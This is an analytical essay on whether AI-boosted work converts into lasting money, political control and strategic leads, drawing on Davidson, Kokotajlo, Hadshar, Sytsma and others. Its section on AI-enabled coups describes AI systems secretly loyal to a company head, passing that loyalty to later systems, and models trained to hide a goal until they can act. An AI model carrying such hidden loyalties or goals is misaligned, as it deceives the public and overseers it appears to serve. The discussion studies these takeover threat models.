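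Per conversation, the AI did only about 1.5 times as well as an elite debater and 1.9 times as well as a professional canvasser. Its larger advantage is that it can talk to many people at once, but they have to be willing, and the people in these experiments were paid. If a campaign got 2 per cent of voters to have a conversation this long, average agreement among all voters would rise by about a quarter of a point, and less than a twentieth of a point would remain ten months later. Finding more willing listeners would help such a campaign more than better arguments would. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that in mass persuasion generally, how many people see a message often matters more than how convincing it is.

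Even a campaign that changed many minds might not change a law. Suppose a bill needs the approval of a committee, two chambers of parliament and a president, and has a 50 per cent chance with each. Its chance of becoming law is then about 6 per cent. If better advocacy raises each chance to 60 per cent, the overall chance roughly doubles to 13 per cent, but the bill will still probably fail. A minister may privately agree with the policy institute and still vote against the bill because of party orders, a coalition deal or a budget that somebody else controls.

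People in institutions also listen most to those they know. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The institute's staff have spent years getting to know officials, and extra briefings can't replace that in a few months. Rival campaigns can also use AI, which may cancel out much of the effect. The companies that supply the AI would still gain some influence, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

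The results matter more for small groups that have money or want to raise it. A charity with no canvassers could raise money very cheaply by text message, and a party could make its case to every undecided voter who agreed to chat in the week before an election. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI for such conversations. The experiments suggest that this would work well for a short time, which may be enough to decide a close election.

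### Control of institutions

A leader who controls an institution can act without persuading everyone in it, but still needs people to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, leak or strike. This spreads power more widely than any constitution does on paper. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove this dependence, and the paper describes three ways that could help a small group seize a state.

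The most open way to gain power is for a leader to replace people with AI systems that obey the leader personally. A head of state might insist that AI in the armed forces and the civil service follow his orders above the law. Opponents could see this happening but might lack the power to stop it, especially if the armed forces had rushed to adopt AI because they feared a rival country.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. They would appear to serve the public while working for, say, the head of the company that made them, and they could build the same loyalty into later systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. This shows that hidden loyalties are possible, but it gives little evidence about whether one could survive a careful army's testing.

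The third risk is that a few people might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. They could use it to plan how to gain power by ordinary political means, or to make the other two risks worse.

The whole argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, which Davidson and colleagues say is far beyond what existed in 2025. The first two risks also arise only if governments or armies are already using such AI. The argument therefore applies to the last part of the human-led period, when a leader still sets the goals but needs very few people to carry them out. If that part lasts only weeks, there may be no time to put loyal systems in place, unless governments have already automated much of their work with less capable AI.

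Checks on power would also disappear on a smaller scale, within a company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, while an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Public shareholders can therefore supply $81.3 billion without being able to outvote the founders on those matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. On that reading, the employees are a real check on the founders today, but they would be a much weaker one if AI had taken over most of their jobs.

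Hadshar agrees that sudden seizures of power are a serious danger, but she puts more weight than Davidson does on two slower changes. AI could make a few people and companies extremely rich while most people's work loses its value. The public could also understand less of what is happening, because events move too fast to follow or powerful people deliberately confuse everyone else. She worries most about these happening together.

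Money, control and influence would each make the others easier to gain. Rich companies could buy more AI labour and use it to understand events better than anyone else, make deals and turn the public against their opponents. A confused public would be slower to notice that power was shifting, so anyone trying to seize it would meet less resistance. Whoever succeeded could then take more of the money and control more of what people heard. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose candidates with help from biased AI, voters reward whoever promises the largest handouts, and a small group makes the most important decisions.

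Qureshi objected that almost nobody wants this, including most people who are powerful now, and that voters and rich rivals would fight it. She also mentioned research suggesting that people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many assume. Hadshar replied that resistance might come too late if change was sudden, that people might have more pressing worries, such as war or losing their jobs, and that those in charge might pay off anyone who could stop them. She accepted that better fact-checking tools might leave people understanding the world better than before. Hadshar's account shows how these dangers could combine but doesn't establish that they will. The objection about resistance seems stronger the more time people have to organise.

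The economic part would probably take longer than a year. Hadshar compares it to oil money, which weakens democracy because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, which is still a democracy, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in roughly $118 billion a year, about 2 per cent of what the US federal government collects. Even if the government took all of it, it would still depend overwhelmingly on people who work.

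Hadshar also expects damage to public understanding to build up too slowly to matter much in a very fast takeoff. A head of state who deploys loyal AI doesn't need a large intelligence explosion or one company far ahead of the rest. So in her account, sudden seizures of power are the main danger in a very fast takeoff, and slower changes matter mostly if they began years before.

### Time and cooperation

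| Route | What still takes calendar time | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Making chips and building data centres | Customers, investors and suppliers |
| Technology and military strength | Testing, production and training | Governments, manufacturers and soldiers |
| Persuasion and politics | Elections and legislative timetables | Listeners, officials and party leaders |
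| Control of institutions | Putting AI into government and the armed forces | At first most people in the institution, later perhaps very few |

Developing technology depends most on calendar time, because nearly every step after the design happens in the physical world. Raising money and changing individual minds depend on it least. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale, and an AI can change someone's opinion in 15 minutes. But the next step is slow in both cases, whether it is buying chips with the money or getting a law changed once opinions have shifted.

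The first three routes depend throughout on other people's consent, which more work can't force. Suppliers can raise prices or keep their chips, officials can delay, and voters can ignore the messages they receive. Control of institutions is different because it could require less cooperation as AI takes over the work. That makes it the most dangerous route, but few can take it, since somebody has to be in a position to install the AI.

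A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company may already be in that position when the last year begins. The policy institute is not, and even at 5x it would need donors to pay for its work and ministers to act on it.

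## Whether a lead grows or rivals catch up

An organisation that can turn extra work into power still gains nothing on a rival with the same uplift. Its advantage in a contest depends on relative uplift, which is one side's uplift divided by the other's. An institute at 1.5x gets 50% more done than a rival at 1x. An institute at 5x gets far more done than one at 1.5x, but only 25% more than a rival at 4x.

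Rivals often get the same tools at different times, so it is convenient to state a lead in months. If uplift doubles every d months and one side is L months ahead, then

relative uplift = 2^(L/d)

A three-month lead therefore gives the leader 1.7x its rival's uplift if uplift doubles every four months, and 2.8x if it doubles every two months. The table shows how much work the leader and the follower each do in a year when the leader is three months ahead and the follower starts at 1x uplift.

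| Uplift doubles every | Relative uplift | Follower's effective years | Leader's effective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2x | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 months | 2.8x | 15.1 | 42.8 |

A three-month lead is worth about three extra months of work in the top row and almost 28 extra years in the bottom row. But the bottom row requires the follower's uplift to reach 64x while people still direct the work, and bottlenecks make that unlikely. A ceiling on uplift also helps the follower. If neither side can get beyond 20x, the follower reaches 20x three months after the leader, and relative uplift falls back to 1.

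The gap widens further if growth accelerates. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares this to a bicycle race. Two riders 30 seconds apart keep the same distance on a flat road, but the distance grows when the road turns downhill, even though the second rider is still 30 seconds behind. Something like this happened in the Industrial Revolution. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although the new technology eventually reached Mali.

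### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom, is a position that would let its holder achieve complete domination. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that an AI project could gain one without leaping far ahead of everyone else overnight, although people often associate the term with such a leap. He accepted Christiano's picture of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still put the chance that a single AI project could take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

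Kokotajlo argues from military history that a 30-year lead in technology would have been decisive at several points in the last 300 years. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress goes 10 times as fast, a three-year lead contains as much progress as a 30-year lead did, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months does. Leads of these lengths are common in technology.

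The leader also has to keep its lead. Kokotajlo expected the top AI companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their discoveries to themselves and living on money from investors or a government. The leader could still use everything others published as well as its own secret ideas, so it would not need to innovate faster than everyone else combined to stay ahead. He expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, because they depend on people. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own bomb.

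The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because better weapons don't guarantee control. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, when most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, and still failed politically. Kokotajlo also makes an arithmetic slip when the lead in his scenario shrinks to six months, which he equates to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. It would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

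### Christiano's objection

Christiano replied that keeping technology secret is expensive. A company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research, so a company that refuses to sell should fall behind. Suppose two laboratories each spend $10 billion a year. One sells its AI, doubles its revenue every year and reinvests it, while the other has a fixed grant. After three years, the first spends $80 billion a year and the second still spends $10 billion.

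Christiano also thought that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending. At that size it would look more like a coalition of states than a company. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about a thousandth of world output, and it would have to double almost ten times to match the rest of the world. He did accept that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up.

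Kokotajlo answered that AI companies had survived for years without a profit, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. A company could also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. But he conceded that in a very fast boom, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be poor compared with those funding its rivals a year later.

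Anthropic's finances support Kokotajlo's argument for a period as short as a year. In autumn 2026, its cash and short-term investments were almost twice the purchase and lease payments due within twelve months. It could have made those payments without any sales revenue, although it would also have had to pay staff and placate shareholders. Christiano's objection is much stronger if takeoff lasts several years.

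Kokotajlo also answers the point about size by arguing that small groups sometimes take over large ones. Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and soldiers and ruled it about three years later. Kokotajlo imagines a company with better technology than anyone else gaining control of the government through lobbying and activism, not by fighting the US Army. In that case the company would need a lead over the people it has to persuade or outwit, and the size of the world economy would matter less.

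### Months and ideas

The most serious criticism of Kokotajlo's argument is his own. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks, and the time the rival would need to get them.

Suppose a leader and its rival each make 100 useful discoveries a year, and the leader is three years ahead, so it has 300 discoveries the rival lacks. Then AI makes research ten times as fast for both. The rival can now make 300 discoveries in 0.3 years, so the lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths even though the gap is still 300 discoveries. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to accumulate 3,000 secret discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century, which no country managed.

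How a lead changes depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project discovers everything for itself, Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on the way to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If the leader finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public research, the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

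Relative uplift stays the same if progress speeds up equally for both sides and the lead shrinks in proportion. When uplift doubles every four months, a three-month lead gives a relative uplift of 2^(3/4), or 1.7x. If progress then becomes twice as fast for both sides, uplift doubles every two months, but the follower also needs only half as long to make the same progress. Its delay falls to six weeks, and relative uplift is 2^(1.5/2), which is still 1.7x. It would rise to 2.8x only if the lead stayed at three months while everything else sped up. That could happen if the delay comes from something AI doesn't shorten, such as a government licence or a company's policy of releasing models three months late.

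Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong but kept its conclusion. He still thought that faster progress would make a shorter lead decisive, and that leads of the necessary length were common. He added that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage, so the concentration of research matters as much as its speed.

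### When growth accelerates

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) asks whether a country could dominate without any military advantage, by growing until its economy dwarfed everyone else's. Davidson calls his answer speculative. It applies mostly to the period after AI can do nearly all work, including physical work, but it also shows how valuable an early lead could be.

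At a constant growth rate, relative size never changes. An economy 10 per cent larger than its rival stays 10 per cent larger if both grow by 3 per cent a year. Davidson thinks growth could instead keep accelerating, because AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much. A simple formula for accelerating growth is

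Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the pace. In this formula an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If k is 1 and the two economies start at 1/10 and 1/11, the leader's output is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t).

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
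|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 20% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 1,000% | 91% | 11 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind. For nine years this lag hardly seems to matter, but then the leader's economy becomes 11 times as large as the follower's. The formula gives the leader infinite output by year ten, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. How much larger the leader's economy gets depends on how long growth keeps accelerating.

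The table also assumes that the economies do not interact. If every new idea spread immediately and both growth rates depended on their combined output, the ratio would stay at 1.1 forever. Trade has a similar effect. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large as that of the United States and would grow faster.

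Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs several things before it can outgrow the rest of the world, including more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that share. He thinks the United States could reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

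A country that cuts its trade ties also has to accept lower output for a while. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they might recover that loss quickly, and a country could reduce the loss by cutting its ties gradually.

The hardest condition to meet is stopping others from copying the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI and robots abroad, and buyers could take the robots apart to copy them. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce by announcing it with a graph of its results. Davidson thinks the US government would have to block many profitable sales, against the wishes of its own companies and many voters. He thinks it would be most likely to do this if a small group has seized power, or if a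 group of allies wants to keep AI from authoritarian countries.

Members of such a bloc might also fear being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't think this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent a breakaway, or allies with a strong common ideology. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would prevent one country or bloc from reaching 90 per cent of world output.

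### Copying a faster rival

Kokotajlo thought Davidson had overestimated how much copying would help. People need months to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and start producing it. If the leader's economy were moving at 100 times the normal pace, the copy would be decades out of date by the time it reached the market. Spying would also become harder, because hardly any human staff would know the secrets.

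Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, when the copier starts with more clues. It turned out that Kokotajlo was imagining one country with superintelligence and others with only human engineers, while Davidson assumed the others would have strong AI too. Suppose human engineers would need a year to copy a product, and the leader's progress runs at 100 times the normal pace. By the time they finished, the leader would have made 100 years of progress at the normal pace.

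| How much AI speeds up the follower's copying | Time to make the copy | Normal years of progress the leader makes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 months | 100 |
| 10x | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 50x | 1 week | 2 |
| 100x | 4 days | 1 |

How far the follower falls behind depends only on relative uplift, the ratio of the two speeds. Kokotajlo guessed that in a very fast takeoff, users of six-month-old AI would be about 100 times slower than the leader. Davidson compared the same gap to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that Germany, for example, might be unable to catch up using Chinese AI that was six months behind.

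But he saw two other ways for Germany to catch up. First, if several American companies had equally good AI, competition might lead one of them to sell it to German manufacturers, who could use it to copy American products. Second, once AI software stopped improving so quickly, everyone would soon have AI of similar quality. If building the new factories and robots then took years, latecomers could still build their own. Kokotajlo expected the leader to build factories while its software was still improving, so it would already have most of the world's useful production by the time others got comparable AI. Davidson replied that this would require factories and machines to double in less than three months, and that nobody knows whether they could.

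Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could get round ASML by buying it, stealing its data, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. He added that few other firms have such a strong position, and Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for the leader.

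Davidson's assumption fits the last year before superintelligence better, because nobody would have superintelligence yet and rivals would probably have their own AI. If AI made the leader 10 times faster and the follower 5 times faster, the follower would need about ten weeks to copy a year's work, and the leader would make two more years' worth of progress in that time. The follower would stay behind, but by much less than in Kokotajlo's example. It would do worse if its AI were good at office work but poor at engineering, because the AI would then speed up copying less.

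### A lead that feeds itself

A country could also get steadily further ahead without a decisive military advantage or AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Sytsma (2026) at the research organisation RAND, models two economies that use advanced AI to compete. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as an early lead that reinforces itself, so the gap keeps widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time.

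The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI and in how widely it uses AI. In the simplest case,

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both in logarithms. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for instance because rivals copy. β measures how much wider use helps to improve AI, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If both λs are negative, the lead still grows whenever

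βρ > λₓλ_z

For example, if each gap closes by 20 per cent a year when nothing adds to it, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year. Rivals copy at the same rate in both cases, but in the second the leader learns faster than they copy.

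If λₓ is positive, better AI directly helps produce still better AI, so the gap widens even if wider use adds nothing. A chip shortage can also protect the leader by creating another feedback loop, in which the richer country buys more chips, uses more AI, learns more from using it and becomes richer still.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different inputs, and the gap between leader and follower tended to widen in almost four-fifths of them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more common but had little effect on whether the gap widened at all. When investment responded quickly, the share of simulations reaching a 100-fold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

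Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from very wide ranges, so these shares are not real-world probabilities. λₓ ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and in the five-eighths of draws where it was positive, a lead in quality was self-reinforcing from the start. About 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps came from those draws. When the gap widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

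The gap also takes much longer than a year to grow large, averaging about ten years to reach 100-fold when AI improved itself and longer otherwise. The model assumes that AI can replace all human labour, which would happen at or after the end of the human-led period. A lead gained in the last year could therefore look small when superintelligence arrives and still grow large later.

Past leads in technology have mostly shrunk. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret by law, but spies and entrepreneurs took the designs abroad. Japan and China later grew faster than the United States by adopting technology that others had developed. But the gap between Mali and Britain grew fivefold over two centuries. Copying seems to close a gap when the follower has the money, skills and infrastructure to use what it copies. Sytsma finds that a follower's own efforts also help more when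 AI isn't improving itself. In simulations without self-improving AI, moderately strong restrictions on a leader already five times as rich prevented a 100-fold gap about two-thirds of the time, compared with only 6 per cent of the time in simulations with it.

### Who gets the best models

In the last year before superintelligence, a lead would depend heavily on who can use the newest AI. An AI company's staff can use a model before anyone outside the company can, and METR's measurements at Anthropic covered some models the company hadn't released.

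Customers come next, followed by people who rely on open models, which anyone can download and run. The next table uses invented delays. In it, customers get a model three months after the company's staff, and equally good open models appear four months later.

| Who has to wait | Delay | Staff's relative uplift if uplift doubles every 4 months | Staff's relative uplift if it doubles every 2 months |
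|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 3 months | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| Users of open models | 7 months | 3.4x | 11x |

Uplift in 2026 seems to be growing more slowly than this. Kokotajlo's figures for coding imply that a three-month lead now gives an advantage of about 1.3x, and a seven-month lead about 1.8x. That is useful, but rivals can easily outweigh it with more staff. It becomes hard to outweigh if uplift grows faster and the delays stay the same.

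A company can also release a model but hold back some of what it can do. It might let everyone use the model for office work but let only approved organisations use it to find security holes in software. This could keep the ability away from criminals while defenders repair their systems. It would also give the approved organisations a large relative advantage in hacking, even though their uplift in other work was the same as everyone else's. The company, or a government that pressured it, would decide which organisations to approve.

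Many organisations will not make good use of AI even when they can buy it. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest and have less reliable electricity. The post estimates the delay as

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

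If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years later. Poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones, so getting access to a technology takes less time than putting it to productive use.

Inside rich countries, the delay comes more from habits and rules than from wages. A policy institute that takes a year to approve a new model is a year behind, even if it could have bought the model the day it was released. This sort of delay doesn't shrink by itself when AI progress speeds up, so the same year's wait leaves the institute further behind in capability.

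### Which actors this favours

AI laboratories gain most from early access because they can use a new model in their own research at once, without outside approval. But they own very little of the physical economy. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Davidson calculates that a company starting with $1 trillion of it would have to double that every month for nine months to overtake everyone else. He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, so the company would have to stay ahead for almost nine years. He later came to think faster doubling more plausible, because the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI, but he still thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world.

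The governments of countries with leading laboratories can do things that no company can, such as block exports, demand early access, tax profits and bring in allies. But they are slow to adopt new tools, so a government may have the right to use the best AI and still get little uplift from it. It may also misjudge how far ahead it is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win a war. They also note that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A country that feared it was about to fall behind for good might attack anyway.

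Large customers have the factories, data and clients that AI companies lack, and they do well if several laboratories compete to sell to them. Davidson thinks that with such competition, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains from using American AI, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains itself. Governments without a leading laboratory are in much the same position, and can also tax what their own industry produces.

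The public gets the best models last and has the least time and money to use them. People may still become much better off in absolute terms while falling behind everyone with earlier access. A slower takeoff would help them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it would probably leave many actors with advanced AI, because developers would license copies for various uses and competitors would have time to build alternatives.

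A policy institute buys its AI like any other customer, so a rival doesn't need to copy any secret technology to catch up. If the rival is at 1x because its lawyers are cautious, the lead ends some weeks or months after they change their minds. If the rival can't afford the best models, it has to wait for prices to fall or for an open model to catch up, which may take longer than the year that remains.

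## Whether power gained beforehand lasts after superintelligence

Suppose the policy institute has turned its extra work into money, laws and friends in government by the day superintelligence arrives. From then on, AI can do everything the institute's staff did better than they could. The institute's lead lasts only if money, laws and government positions still give it an advantage after human work has stopped doing so.

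People who expect starting resources to matter more than ever point out that talent is hard to buy today. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane on the profits of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley, who had far more funding. If money could buy copies of AI workers, as in Hadshar's example of the billionaire, this difficulty would disappear. Newcomers with talent but no money would then have nothing to offer investors, who could put AI in charge of a start-up instead of backing a human founder.

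Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why wealth has not piled up in this way before. Machines, factories and other capital have always needed people to run them. Two workers get little use out of a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise. Once robots can use the hammers too, this correction stops. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

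### Equal returns and fixed shares

If AI does all the work and everyone can get equally good AI investment advice, everyone's wealth might grow at the same rate. Suppose one institute enters the singularity with $50 million and its rival with $10 million, and both funds double ten times. The funds would grow 1,024-fold, to $51.2 billion and $10.2 billion, and the ratio would still be five to one. The rival could buy things neither institute could have afforded before, but the richer institute could still outbid it in any auction.

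The period just before the singularity could matter a great deal. Shares in AI companies might rise far more than other assets, so inequality could grow sharply shortly before the ranking of who owns most becomes fixed.

A small difference in returns can change the ranking. In the next table, one fund doubles every nine months and the other every ten.

| Time | Doublings of the faster fund | Ratio if the richer institute has the faster fund | Ratio if the poorer institute has it |
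|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 7.5 years | 10 | 10 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 15 years | 20 | 20 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 22.5 years | 30 | 40 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |

At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, such a small difference would take 30 doublings, or about 700 years, to have this effect. Thirty doublings make a fund about a billion times as large. Physics seems to leave room for that much growth, though perhaps not in 22 years. Forethought calculates that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would raise energy use by more than a billionfold.

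Trammell and Patel expect the differences to favour the rich. In their account, inequality stabilises only if everybody pays the same tax rate, saves the same proportion, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to their wealth. Even then, they suggest it would stabilise at an extreme level, with an income Gini coefficient of around 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The figure for the United States is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

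They think inequality would then keep growing, because the rich save more and can make investments that others can't. Private firms, which don't sell shares to the public, held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Much of their value lies in secret technology that only large investors can afford to investigate. AI might narrow the gap by making such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but it would be surprising if the poor ever earned more than the rich.

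Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by Brian Albrecht, objects that they skip the most likely stage between today's economy and one in which workers earn nothing. In that stage, capital takes perhaps 60 or 70 per cent of income and wages still matter. Workers' share would fall to zero only if people had no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital kept earning enough to attract new savings however much of it there was. Superintelligence as defined here covers only cognitive work, so people might keep earning money from physical work for some time after it arrives. Newcomers could then still save and rise, and the ranking would become fixed later or not at all.

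Albrecht also points out that the progress that lets AI replace workers makes last year's AI obsolete. If $100 of chips earns $100 in a year but loses $70 in value, the owner is only $30 better off. An institute that put its endowment into chips just before the singularity might find them nearly worthless a few years later.

### Entrenchment with weaker AI

Political power could also last if the people who gain it go on to control superintelligence. Forethought argues that during an intelligence explosion, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Nobody else could then use the superintelligence that came later to restore the balance of power. Forethought expects this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because it is easier for AI to help willing people who already hold a lot of power.

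Controlling a population also seems to require less than superintelligence. Surveillance needs AI that can search huge amounts of video and messages for signs of dissent, and governments already use AI to watch video. Armed drones need to find and follow people. Neither task requires AI to be a better scientist than any human. A regime could also store a copy of a model that had proved loyal and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, which no dictator has been able to do with generals. If this is right, the people in charge could make themselves very hard to remove while humans still led most other work.

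Milder advantages can last too. A politician who wins a four-year term three months before superintelligence still has most of the term left afterwards. Forethought lists who holds office, or runs an AI company, among the things people can influence early but will find hard to change later. Early leaders could also buy the best sites for power stations, secure scarce minerals, file patents on a huge scale or shape regulations in their favour.

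Russia shows how a temporary advantage can turn into a lasting one. Between the mid-1500s and 1900 it increased its territory 50-fold, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Those weapons are now obsolete, but Russia still has most of the land and remains powerful largely because of it.

However, AI that protects a regime from its own citizens may not protect it from a foreign rival with superintelligence. Suppose a government spends the last year building a loyal drone army, but another country develops superintelligence first. The drones might be useless within weeks. To last, the regime would have to control superintelligence itself or make a deal with those who do.

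*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that neither the president nor Congress could enforce an order that the organisation controlling superintelligence refused to follow, so democracy would continue only with that organisation's permission. The essay allows that slow progress with widely shared control might prevent this, or that a superintelligence might itself protect democracy.

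A reader replied that dozens of serious competitors in rival countries are developing AI, so nobody may get such a monopoly. The reader also argued that overwhelming military superiority did not give the United States stable political control in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan. The point about competitors is stronger, because the United States needed local people to cooperate in those wars, and a ruler with AI soldiers and officials would depend much less on such cooperation.

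### New kinds of capital

Europe's landowning aristocracy held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began, but over the next century or two it became a minor force in the richest countries. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and many of their founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Even a nobleman who understood this would have struggled to buy a share of every new business. Investors have the same problem today, because a fund that holds every listed company misses the start-ups that may replace them.

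Even small losses of share compound as the economy keeps doubling. If the original owners keep 99 per cent of their previous share of all wealth at each doubling, they still have about three-quarters of their original share after 30 doublings. If they keep 90 per cent each time, because the founders and managers of new firms take the rest, they end up with about 4 per cent of it.

Trammell and Patel have a good reply, which is that new founders would stop making fortunes of their own once AI systems were the founders. Somebody would own each AI system and everything it earned. The aristocracy, by contrast, didn't own the industrialists, so it had to share the gains with them.

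This works only while AI stays under its owners' control. If AI agents could keep money of their own, they could reinvest it and dilute human wealth just as the industrialists did. People might also still own the entire economy on paper but have very little say in how it runs. Shareholders already know much less than managers about what happens inside a company, and they would know even less if superintelligent AI ran it in a new industry, at a speed no person could follow.

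A later technology could also wipe out an early lead, as happened when iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. But Britain remained the leading naval power because it had the shipyards and the money to build the new ships. The means to acquire the next technology can last much longer than a lead in any one technology. This suggests that an AI company's present model will not stay valuable for long after superintelligence arrives, but its data centres, contracts and cash flow could help it obtain whatever replaces the model.

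### Taxes and expropriation

Governments could decide that fortunes from before the singularity should not last. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier than taxing the rich is now, as long as democracy survives. Governments would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep much of what they earn, and voters tend to find inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

A tax could reduce the largest fortunes' share of total wealth even if it took much less than they gained each year. Suppose all wealth doubles every year, and the state takes a tenth of the largest fortunes annually but doesn't tax anyone else's savings. Those fortunes would still grow every year, but they would shrink by a tenth a year relative to other people's savings. After 22 years, a fortune that began 1,000 times as large as someone's savings would be about 100 times as large.

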